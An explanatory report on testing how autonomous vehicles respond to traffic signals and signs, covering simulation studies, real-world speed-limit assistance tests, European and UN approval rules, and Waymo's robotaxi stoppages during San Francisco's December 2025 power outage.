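With both detectors, LMDrive had its fewest red-light violations but a lower driving score than with either detector alone. The researchers suggest that redundant or conflicting sentences may have distracted the model. As with DriveZero, a higher driving score didn't mean fewer red-light violations.

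The driving scores differ by only a few points, and the researchers note that both systems' results vary with the model of graphics processor. The 64% fall in BEVDriver's red-light violations with the light detector is more convincing. But the researchers had adapted the detector to CARLA's lights, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would read an unfamiliar signal.

### Searching for broken traffic laws

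A fixed set of routes reveals only the failures that its designers thought to include. Other researchers let a program search for scenes in which the car breaks the law. In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) first translated Chinese traffic laws into formulas that a computer can check. One formula requires the car's speed to fall below 0.5 km/h within three time steps if the light is red and the car is near the stop line and not turning right.

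The program measures how close each drive came to a violation. If the speed limit is 80 km/h, a drive that peaks at 75 is closer than one that peaks at 50. The program keeps the scenes where the drive came closest, combines them and changes details such as the weather or the speed of other vehicles. It then runs the new scenes and repeats the process.

Versions 5.0 and 6.0 of Baidu's Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws tested, and 173 test cases ended in accidents. In some, Apollo had reached the stop line when the light turned yellow, hesitated, and then crossed on red. In others, it rushed through a yellow light or stayed still at a green one. The search was only partly responsible for these results. At a T-junction with signals, it found an average of 25 out of 82 possible ways for Apollo 6.0 to break the laws, while random scenes revealed 21.

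Sun and colleagues could write rules for arrows, flashing lights and unlit signals, but they couldn't test the laws about arrows or flashing yellow lights because the simulator and its maps didn't support those signals. The program never changed the signals themselves.

Two 2026 studies built on this work. In *ROMAN*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 12,800 scenes from LawBreaker to compose more dangerous ones. The new scenes led Apollo 8.0 to violate all 81 of the study's traffic-law formulas. At junctions of two-way roads, each scene led to an average of 6.4 violations, compared with 4.1 for LawBreaker. Some of these violations may come from the same mistake, since a car that hesitates at yellow and then crosses on red breaks two rules.

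In *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn the text of a law into a starting scene. Their program then either adds vehicles that block the legal path or clears the way to where a violation would occur. It made Apollo 7.0 break all ten rules tested. It took 3 minutes 24 seconds to find the first red-light violation, compared with almost 34 minutes for LawBreaker. This comparison somewhat overstates the new program's advantage, because the program searches for several violations at once but times each one only from when it found the previous one.

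In that study, signals at junctions follow a normal cycle of colours unless the relevant law requires a particular state. Chi and colleagues generate scenes that vary the time, weather and vehicles, and can set the state of a signal. Neither study describes a signal that was moved, added without a map entry or left dark. Apollo's many violations therefore happened at signals that its map already listed.

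*Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) reports 391 crashes or traffic violations for Apollo and 416 for Autoware over ten runs, though the same fault may account for many of them. In one case, Apollo followed the car in front too closely and ran a red light. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) turns reports of real crashes into scenes for an Autoware-based system and checks its driving against California's laws on red lights and stop signs. These scenes are realistic, but they can't include a new kind of signal until a crash at one has been reported.

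### Changes that should not matter

The right way to drive through a complicated scene can be hard to define. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by comparing two drives. The tester changes one detail between them and states in advance how the driving should change, if at all.

*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) uses eleven such rules. One requires a car avoiding an obstacle to steer the same way when the tester adds other road users. In *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024), a program searches for scenes and changes that break such rules. Its description of a scene includes traffic signs as well as weather, vehicles and pedestrians.

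Some of the Fail2Drive routes work the same way. The researchers placed roadworks in a neighbouring lane or a crowd on the pavement, where a car should drive on. Most systems did, but PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10% slower on average. PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way, apparently because the mailbox resembled the cones at CARLA's roadworks. This swerve is an example of a shortcut, and it could cause a collision.

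Similar tests could check whether a car relies on irrelevant features of a signal. The tester could change the colour of the pole, turn the housing from vertical to horizontal or move the signal two metres along its overhead arm. None of these changes should affect where the car stops. *TigAug* (2025) already changes the position and state of lights in recorded images to test detectors, and *AutoMT* (2025) compares its own method with others that add lights or signs to a scene. A closed-loop version of these tests would also show whether the car stopped.

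### When the simulator supplies the colour

In many simulated tests, the simulator bypasses the cameras and sends the driving software the correct state of each signal. These tests cover the car's decisions but not its ability to recognize a signal, so glare, an unusual housing or a new LED can't cause a mistake.

*ViSTA* (2021) describes this problem in tests of Apollo. Its researchers changed the weather in one scene and saw no effect, because the simulator was bypassing part of Apollo's perception. In another scene, Apollo failed to detect a traffic signal at a simple junction, and the researchers concluded that it seemed to get information about signals only from its map.

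A driving system can look safer in simulation when it is given correct data instead of having to detect its surroundings itself. *A Software Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a CARLA entry that ran more red lights when it had to detect the lights and stop lines itself. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) tested Apollo with its perception running and found a similar weakness with pedestrians. Apollo stopped detecting a pedestrian for a few images, planned a path as if the road were clear, and detected the pedestrian again too late to avoid a collision.

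CARLA's public ranking is stricter because it bans entrants from using the simulator's correct answers, so their systems have to read the signals from camera images. These images are still simpler than those from a real street, and CARLA's towns contain only a few signal designs.

### A test with an unmapped signal

The failure that Urmson described in 2014 is easy to test in a simulator. The studies above don't report such a test, but it could work as follows:

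1. Choose a junction that is in the car's map and has no signals. Check that the car drives through it normally.
2. Add a signal and a painted stop line to both the simulated world and the car's map. Turn the light red as the car approaches, and check that the car stops. This confirms that it can read the new signal.
3. Delete the signal and stop line from the car's map but leave them in the world. Switch off any messages that give the car the signal's state, so that it has to rely on its sensors.
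4. Repeat the approach with red and green lights, in different weather and at different times of day. Include runs with no car ahead, so that the software can't simply follow another driver.
5. Turn the signal to face a side road and repeat the test. The car should now ignore it.

The car passes a red-light run if its front stays behind the stop line until the light turns green, it waits within ten metres of the line, and it sets off within ten seconds of the change. It passes a green-light or side-road run if it crosses without stopping. The ten metres and ten seconds are examples, but the tester should set the limits before the runs. Without the distance and time limits, a car that froze at every junction would pass all the red-light runs.

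The test program needs a record of the stop line that is separate from the car's map. If it relied on the map, as a tool like DynNPC might, it would find no stop line and record no violation.

The tester can also remove a signal from the simulated world but leave it in the map. The table compares the right action with the likely behaviour of a car that searches for signals only where its map lists them, as Google's did in 2011.

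| Signal in the world | Signal in the map | Right action | Car that relies on its map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Yes | Stop | Stops |
| Red | No | Stop | Drives through |
| None | Yes | Drive on with care | Slows, then waits for a green |
| None | No | Drive on | Drives on |

The difference between the pass rates in the first two rows measures how much the car depends on its map. A few successful runs would prove little, because even after 300 independent runs without a failure, the car's true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence (roughly 3 / 300).

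A mismatch between map and town is fairly easy to create in CARLA. Entrants who use a map receive it as a text file, so a tester could delete one signal from that file and leave the simulated town unchanged.

### Generated worlds

In February 2026, Waymo adopted the Waymo World Model, a trained network that generates scenes for its cars to drive through. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds. The Waymo model produces laser-scanner data as well as camera images. Engineers can change a scene by describing it in words, rearranging its layout or changing how the car drives. Waymo has used it to simulate snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, tornadoes and an elephant.

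A generated world can contain objects that nobody has modelled by hand, and its realistic images test the car's perception more fully than messages from a simulator do. The Waymo World Model can also turn a video from a dashboard camera or phone into a simulation. In principle, engineers could film a portable signal newly installed at roadworks, then use the simulation to test whether a car whose map predates the signal would stop for it.

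The published examples don't involve unmapped or dark signals, so they don't show how Waymo's cars would respond to them. A generated scene can also contain mistakes. If a red lamp briefly turned green or disappeared from one image to the next, the car might run the light because of that error. Engineers would have to check the lamp in every image before concluding that the car caused the failure.

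## Tests with real vehicles and the rules for approval

Road tests expose vehicles to the glare, dirt and flickering lamps that simulators often leave out. Independent testers have mostly used production cars whose software reads speed-limit signs while a person drives. The results are good evidence of how well cameras and maps work on ordinary roads, but weaker evidence about robotaxis, which carry more sensors and must respond to every sign and signal without a driver.

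### Speed limits over 4,500 miles

The European Union has required intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in every new car since July 2024. ISA uses a camera, map data or both to show the driver the current speed limit and signal when the limit changes. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove three cars with ISA for just over 4,500 miles on many kinds of road. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) gives the best and worst results, and Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives figures for all three cars.

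| Car | Correct limit, by distance | Correct limit, at each change | Changes wrong or missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | 25.7% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% | 17.4% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% | 9.7% |

The EU's approval test measures accuracy by distance. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, a car must identify the correct speed limit for at least 90% of a 250-mile drive on a mixture of roads. It must also show a new limit within two seconds of passing the sign. All three cars exceeded 90%, but when Thatcham's engineers checked the display each time the limit changed, the MG's was wrong about one time in four.

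The two measures differ because a car may soon correct a mistake it makes at a sign. Suppose a car drives 100 miles, the limit changes 20 times, and the car gets five of the changes wrong, each for one mile. It has the right limit for 95% of the distance but at only 75% of the changes. If only distance counted, a car could miss every temporary limit on its route and still pass, as long as those limits covered less than a tenth of the road.

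Thatcham's results don't separate new signs from old ones, so they can't show how many errors came from outdated maps. The Tesla's results offer some hints, as it did worse in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, and had trouble with LED signs. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, says the BMW combines map data with live camera images to handle fixed, variable and temporary limits. That may be why it did best. It still got one change in ten wrong, and its errors were larger than the Tesla's, which were usually 10 mph.

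Euro NCAP had already rated speed assistance "adequate" in the MG and in the BMW 5 Series, which includes the i5. Its older procedure included about 60 miles on the road plus track tests, while the new one covers around 1,200 miles in at least three European countries. Even with the shorter procedure, Euro NCAP graded the BYD Atto 3 "not recommended" for assisted driving in 2024, partly because its speed assistance did not interpret road signs correctly, according to *Euro NCAP grades 5 cars for assisted driving* (2024). In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has drafted a comparable rating in its *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026), which covers the display of the limit and the warnings for exceeding it.

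### Signs that stay in memory

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, describes tests of whether altered signs that fool recognisers in the laboratory also fool commercial cars. Some alterations worked every time against one function of one car, but most did not work on other models, and the overall success rate was far lower than earlier laboratory work had suggested.

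The researchers traced much of this to memory. When a car detects a sign, its software can store the sign and keep showing it after the camera loses sight of it. When the team hid signs that the cars had already detected, three of the four models tested still had the sign in memory up to 60 seconds later.

Memory makes a real sign harder to miss. Suppose a sign is so dirty that the recogniser detects it in only 10% of images, and the car takes 20 images on the approach. If the images were independent and one detection were enough to store the sign, the chance of storing it would be

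1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

By the same arithmetic, if the recogniser mistakes an advertisement for a speed limit in 10% of images, the car has an 88% chance of storing a limit that doesn't exist, and may keep displaying it after the advertisement is out of view. Developers can reduce this risk by requiring several detections before the software stores a sign, but the car will then miss more dirty signs.

Another reason cars handle signs better than signals is that a sign's message is constant, so software can store it. But a flagger's paddle often has STOP on one side and SLOW on the other, so software that stored STOP could keep a car waiting after the flagger had turned the paddle to SLOW. A traffic signal changes much more often, and a stored green soon becomes dangerous.

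### Obeying the wrong sign

A car that readily follows new signs will sometimes follow one that does not apply to it. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* warns owners that the system may go wrong when a sign is attached to another vehicle or stands between the main road and an exit. Kia repeats both warnings in its American manual for 2026. In these cases the camera may read the number correctly, but the system applies a limit that is not meant for the car.

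All three of Thatcham's cars displayed limits that are not legal on British roads, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Some of the low readings may have come from real signs, since landowners post such limits in car parks and on private drives. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's principal engineer for driver assistance, wants manufacturers to filter out any value that a country doesn't use. That is a sensible fix for a reading of 100 mph, but it doesn't help when the car reads a genuine limit meant for another road. If the driver has linked the limit to adaptive cruise control, the car may brake hard for no reason visible to drivers behind.

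Stop signs have caused similar errors. In 2020, security researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel showed that a road sign flashed for a fraction of a second in a digital billboard advertisement could make a Tesla on Autopilot stop in the road. Projected images could also fool driver-assistance systems. The researchers proposed checking an object's surroundings, surface and reflected light as well as its shape. The cars they used are now several hardware generations old, so the experiment is better evidence of the kind of error than of how often it happens today.

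In a widely shared online video from Arizona, Waymo robotaxis stopped for a man at the roadside wearing a T-shirt printed with a large stop sign. A handful of passes is too few to estimate an error rate, and the cars may have been reacting partly to the man himself.

Flaggers and school crossing guards hold stop signs in their hands, so a car that ignores a stop sign on a T-shirt because it isn't on a post might ignore theirs too. That rule would be easy to write, but the software has to use finer differences, such as whether the person is standing in the road and holding the sign up to traffic. Until it can do that reliably, stopping for the occasional T-shirt is probably the better mistake on a slow street, though this is less clear on a fast road.

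### What European approval tests cover

The EU's rules on intelligent speed assistance (ISA), Regulation 2021/1958, cover speed limits, not traffic signals. The technical annex that the Council of the EU published in 2021 requires manufacturers to minimize errors in real driving on the EU's public roads. A car on its 250-mile test drive encounters only the signs along its route, which may not include a temporary one.

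Fully automated vehicles come under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Before a manufacturer can sell a type of vehicle, a national authority has to approve it. Officials or their technical service must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, which simulation can't replace. On public roads, where the vehicle's operational design domain includes them, these cover:

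- T-junctions and crossroads, with and without traffic lights
- signal lights, an officer's order to stop, or both, with the vehicle going straight on, turning left and turning right
- different speed-limit signs
- temporary changes such as roadworks that crews have marked with signs, cones or other signals.

Testers must run each of these tests with no vehicle ahead, with a car ahead, and with a powered two-wheeler ahead. The run with no vehicle ahead can reveal whether a network has learned to follow the car in front.

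The list has no test with a dark signal or with a signal missing from the vehicle's map. Testers can include a case where an officer's order conflicts with a green light, but they can also meet the requirement by testing the officer and the light separately. They could use a portable signal to test temporary changes, but a few cones and a sign would also meet that requirement.

The authority chooses the test parameters, such as speed, and can add any scenario within the vehicle's operational design domain. An official who thought of it could therefore ask for a test at a dark signal. However, the manufacturer defines the domain, and the authority must leave out scenarios outside it, so a manufacturer that excluded dark signals would avoid that test.

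Even with this exclusion, the vehicle must recognise that it has left its domain and bring itself to a safe stop. That might be acceptable for one vehicle, but a power cut could stop a whole fleet at once. The regulation's tests are also meant to confirm that vehicles don't disrupt traffic by stopping in their lanes too often, so an official has grounds to question the exclusion.

Maps can also limit what a track test shows. The regulation lets manufacturers modify a vehicle for testing, for example by changing its map data, provided that this doesn't affect the results. A vehicle that depends on a prior map needs a map of the private track where it is tested. If engineers include every signal in that map, the test will show only how the vehicle handles mapped signals. To test how it handles unmapped ones, an authority would have to install a signal after the engineers had finished the map,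 or find one newly installed on a public road.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. It added detailed tests for automated parking at up to 30 km/h but did not change the tests for junctions and signals. Most other fully automated vehicles remain under a scheme that limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year in the EU.

### Rules in the rest of the world

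In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They consist of a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a parallel Global Technical Regulation for countries with other systems, such as the United States. The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and the draft will count as adopted six months after that notice unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

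According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that both texts rely more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks. The reports mention no compulsory test with a dark, altered or conflicting signal. Manufacturers must show in simulation, on tracks and on public roads that their vehicles obey traffic rules, and they choose most of the scenarios themselves.

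The draft Global Technical Regulation lets authorities require demonstrations, audits or extra tests, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Officials are also writing guidance on how to apply the rules, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) lists confirmatory testing among its subjects. That guidance would be a natural place to mention dark signals and outdated maps.

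China's national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. Chinese representatives also presented a method for checking whether automated vehicles obey traffic law, which GlobalAutoRegs (2025) summarises. The method divides driving into 12 core tasks with 398 evaluation criteria, and combines simulation, closed tracks and public roads. Such a long list makes it harder for a manufacturer to overlook a familiar situation, but it helps with changed signals only if at least one criterion covers them. Because the list is fixed, companies can also train their vehicles specifically to meet it.

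The United States has no federal driving test for automated vehicles. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for them. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, argues that these standards should cover situations where a police officer waves traffic through against the signal, and should require manufacturers to demonstrate what the vehicle does when its confidence drops. California has long granted permits based on manufacturers' own tests and their certification that the vehicles obey traffic law, so manufacturers, not the state, have decided which signals to test.

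### Searching for hazards and arguing for safety

Traditional safety engineering concentrates on broken parts, but in 2014 Google's car could have run a red light with every camera, computer and brake working as designed. The international standard ISO 21448 covers this kind of danger under the term "safety of the intended functionality".

ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazards and look for unknown ones, for instance by driving in new places, varying simulated scenes and analysing where a sensor might fail. An unmapped signal has been a known hazard since at least 2014, but a new kind of arrow that no engineer on the team has seen is an unknown hazard until somebody finds it.

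The EU regulation's definition of operational safety also covers missed and false detections by a system that has no fault, and it requires the people who assess a manufacturer's safety concept to be competent in an earlier version of ISO 21448. A manufacturer that had never considered outdated maps would therefore struggle to justify its analysis, even though no compulsory road test includes an outdated map.

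UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. A company claiming that its car stops for a red light missing from the car's map would need evidence for every step from detecting the light to braking. An independent assessor reviews the argument, and the company must keep checking it after launch. For example, the company could count how often its cars detect signals missing from the map and compare that count with what it had assumed.

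Neither standard sets a list of junctions or a pass mark. Supporters see this as a strength, because no committee can list every odd signal, and a company that has to defend its reasoning may discover gaps that a fixed test would miss. However, a safety case depends on what its writers and reviewers think to include. If nobody thinks of a signal that changes from a red arrow to a flashing yellow one, the safety case can look complete without it. A short list of compulsory tests would guard against the omissions that engineers already know about.

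### How much a clean record proves

Physical tests are slow, so testers can seldom run many of them. Suppose a car fails on a share p of signal layouts, and testers pick n layouts at random. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Layouts passed without failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
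|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A car that fails on one layout in ten has a 35% chance of passing ten tests in a row. One failure in thirty tests, instead of none, would raise the upper limit on the car's estimated failure rate from about 10% to 15%.

The NDSS study ran each set-up only three times. Three identical results can show that an effect is real, but they are weak evidence of how reliable it is. The EU's signal test has three movements and three traffic conditions, so running each combination once gives nine runs. Even if the runs were independent, nine passes would allow a failure rate of up to 28%. Euro NCAP's protocol for speed assistance in trucks (2025) describes its test as an independent check on the manufacturer's evidence, not as statistically significant proof.

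The formula also assumes that the layouts are varied and chosen at random. Thirty runs at one junction provide very little evidence about other junctions. If the manufacturer picks the junctions, the failure rate elsewhere could be higher than the table shows. However, random selection often misses unusual signals. If one signal in a hundred is dark, a random sample of thirty has a 74% chance of including no dark signals.

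It is even harder to prove through driving alone that a vehicle rarely kills anyone. The EU regulation gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. To show at 95% confidence that it meets this target, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death. That would take a thousand vehicles almost three and a half years of driving day and night, and after any major software change, the earlier hours might no longer count.

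Small tests are much better at exposing a fault that occurs every time than at showing that a system is reliable. An authority with time for thirty runs could spend five on each of six changes, such as a dark signal, a moved one and one missing from the map. Five passes on one change would still allow a failure rate of up to 45%, so they would be weak evidence of reliability. But a car that never looks for unmapped lights, like Google's in 2014, would fail the first time it reached a red one on an empty road.

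## San Francisco's dark signals in December 2025

No approval rule described so far requires a test at a dark signal. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city. Many traffic lights went out, and hundreds of driverless cars encountered dark signals that afternoon.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service, that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo detected the first dark signals at about noon. It started bringing cars back to its depots at about 3 p.m. because some of its buildings had lost power, but it reported no notable trouble at junctions before about 5 p.m. Cars then began sending remote staff far more requests for help than usual, and some stood at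 dark junctions while waiting for an answer.

Michele Riva, a passenger, described one such stop in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025). The car kept moving through quieter streets, even with people crossing, but stopped without warning at a crowded junction with dark signals. Riva spent about three minutes trying to reach customer support, then got out and walked.

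At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire engine headed to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended rides about nine minutes later. It resumed them on Sunday afternoon, except in areas still without power.

### The right rule and a slow check

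Waymo's cars already had a sensible rule for dark signals: treat the junction as a four-way stop, whereas Google's 2011 software would have taken an unlit signal for a yellow one and waited for a green. In the blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the power cut, Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

But a car that was unsure could also ask a remote worker to confirm that it should go. The worker only advises the car on the safest action and doesn't steer it. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment, out of caution. Its lawyer, Jack Stoddard, said the checks had worked in earlier, smaller outages, according to the transcript of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026). This time the requests formed a backlog, and cars that could have crossed safely waited.

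*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that some experts first suspected the power cut had also broken the cars' mobile connection. Waymo's later account instead points to too few answers to the cars' requests. Lost connections may still have played a part, but the company says most of the stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves.

### How the backlog grows

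As an illustration, suppose that 800 cars each request a check once every eight hours on average, which makes 100 requests an hour, and that the remote staff can answer 200 an hour. If the requests were independent of one another, the hourly number would vary around 100 with a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 100), so the staff would be very unlikely to fall behind.

A power cut gives the requests a common cause. If every car asks three times as often, 300 requests arrive each hour while staff still answer 200. After one hour, 100 requests are waiting, and a car that asks then must wait 30 minutes while staff answer them. After two hours, 200 requests are waiting and the delay is an hour.

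| Requests per hour | Answers per hour | Waiting after one hour | Delay for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | Almost none | Very short |
| 150 | 200 | Almost none | Very short |
| 300 | 200 | 100 | 30 minutes |
| 600 | 200 | 400 | 2 hours |

A test with one car, or a small outage, would not reveal the problem, because the delay becomes serious only when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. The backlog also lasts longer than the surge. If requests fell back to 100 an hour after the first hour, staff would need another hour to clear the 100 still waiting.

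In a real queue, a waiting car makes no new requests, which slows the queue's growth, but it can block other cars that then need help too. The order in which staff answer also matters. If five cars are stopped in one lane and the front car's request came last, staff who answer requests in the order they arrive won't free any car with their first four answers, because the front car still blocks the lane.

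Waymo didn't say why requests rose sharply at about 5 p.m., five hours after the first signals failed. The sun set just before five that day, and an unlit signal is harder to see at night. Heavier traffic or more pedestrians could also have caused the increase.

### How many cars stopped, and for how long

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area during those eleven hours. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to retrieve it. Only 829 Waymo vehicles were in the area, so many must have stopped more than once. Some later accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by SFCTA, the county transport authority, misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

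The figure also doesn't give a failure rate at dark signals. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. If all of them had happened at dark signals, there would have been at most about 23 long stops for every 100 successful crossings. The true rate of long stops could be much lower, but the figure excludes stops shorter than two minutes, which can also hold up a busy junction.

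The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) said Waymo had not disclosed the number of requests, the response times or the number of cars stuck at dark signals. Without these figures, outsiders can't check how much of the disruption the backlog caused. The alliance represents Waymo's competitors, but its list is accurate. The alliance also repeated social-media reports of Waymo cars driving through dark junctions without stopping. That would be more dangerous than waiting too long, but a few online comments are weak evidence that it happened.

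*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identified 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another fully blocked a street near an active fire.

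The agency warned that staff had been too busy to record everything, and that it was hard to separate the effect of the cars from the effect of the power cut. Its records still cast some doubt on Waymo's account of a smooth early afternoon. Firefighters arriving at the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo out of the way, and emergency dispatchers were calling the company's hotline from about 3 p.m. The records don't show whether the car at the substation was waiting at a dark signal.

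Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. Suspending rides stops new trips, but the cars still have to park or return to a depot, often through more dark junctions. A backlog that took time to clear would also fit the timing of the reports.

### What the critics said

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith criticised how the cars waited. Under SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, a level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a state of low risk without human help. Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in a live lane, in a way a human driver would not, may belong in level 3, where the system can depend on a person to take over. He wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as low risk. Stopping in the middle of a junction may protect the passenger for a moment, but it moves the risk to other people,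 such as a patient waiting for an ambulance.

Smith also suspected that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. He noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. A company that handles each car separately could easily miss which ones to free first.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025) and did not think the cars' software had failed. The backlog fits his view, although the software had made the cars dependent on the answers. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, disagreed that the situation was exceptional, telling Axios that "California loses power all the time." Both wanted operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets passed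 a certain size, according to LexisNexis' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*.

City officials were most worried about the difficulty of reaching Waymo. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo called the December power cut a "novel challenge", but SFMTA described earlier trouble reaching the company in an emergency. On 8 June 2025, five calls totalling 38 minutes brought no effective response.

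The city asked state regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, joint exercises with local agencies, and data on where and for how long cars stop. The data matters most for judging any later fix, because an operator can't show that stops have become rarer without publishing the count.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo said it was sending its whole fleet an update that gives the cars information about regional outages, so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. By the end of January 2026, the company could mark an area as blacked out and had added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about signals that aren't working.

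Information about an outage could help a car judge whether a signal is dark. Suppose that a camera always reports a dark signal as dark, but also reports one in 1,000 working signals as dark, perhaps because of glare or a flickering lamp. If only one signal in 10,000 is dark on an ordinary day, about 9% of the reports of dark signals are true, and asking for confirmation makes sense. If half the signals in a blacked-out area are dark, 99.9% of the reports are true, so the car has much less reason to ask, even though the image is the same. These figures are illustrative, and Waymo hasn't published how its software uses outage information.

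With information about the outage, a car must still determine when it is safe to enter a crowded junction, which may have been the difficulty in Riva's case. A mistake in the marking could also be dangerous. If the power has returned but the car is still set for dark signals, it may rely too readily on a camera that has missed a red light.

Waymo can prevent a backlog without eliminating the requests. In the queue example, halving them from 300 an hour to 150 would bring them below the 200 that staff can answer. But if the fleet then doubled and the staff didn't grow, the rate would return to 300. The larger the fleet or the outage, the more requests the update has to prevent.

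At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representatives apologised and said that the company had improved its staffing for major incidents. They also described a way of ranking urgent problems, which responds to one of Smith's criticisms. KQED reported that the company employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, about one for every 43. Waymo's representatives wouldn't say how many staff it had added for surges, or commit to linking the cars' software to the city's "avoid the area" notices, which would help keep cars away from emergency scenes.

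### What state regulators did in 2026

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether robotaxis can drive safely on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission oversees the passenger service. Both said in December 2025 that they were looking into the stoppages, and the department said it was drafting rules for remote drivers.

At the commission's hearing on 9 January, Judge Robert Mason asked whether even the number of stopped vehicles was confidential. Stoddard said it was, because rivals could combine it with public information to work out how Waymo uses its fleet. Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily published the count of 1,593 stops, without giving up its claim that it could keep similar data secret.

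The outage came up again when Waymo sought permission to carry passengers in more of California. San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing San Francisco as an example. On 1 May, commission staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its response teams, measures to limit disruption and messages to riders. Staff approved the expansion on 14 August.

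In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff found Waymo's answer "responsive" to their request. Staff were judging whether Waymo's passenger safety plan was complete, so this wasn't a finding that the cars could now handle a citywide power cut. They treated San Diego's objection as outside the scope of that review and left wider policy to a separate proceeding that was still open.

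A state law passed in 2024 addresses the hotline more directly by requiring operators, from 1 July 2026, to let emergency workers reach a human within 30 seconds. That would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on one call, though a faster answer would not by itself have moved the car.

### Other operators and later stoppages

The outage doesn't show whether another company's driverless cars would have done better. Elon Musk said that Tesla's robotaxis were unaffected, but Tesla told the commission that its cars in California had safety drivers who could take over. Amazon's Zoox was also testing vehicles in San Francisco, but its lawyer had no answer ready when Mason asked in January whether the power cut had affected them.

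Waymo's cars have since blocked San Francisco streets for other reasons. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that cars got stuck in holiday traffic on 4 July 2026 and some ran out of charge. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several caused jams on 18 November because they couldn't get through flooded streets. These events show that fixing one cause of mass stoppages leaves others in place, but they didn't test the update for dark signals, which remains unproven in an outage as large as the one that prompted it.

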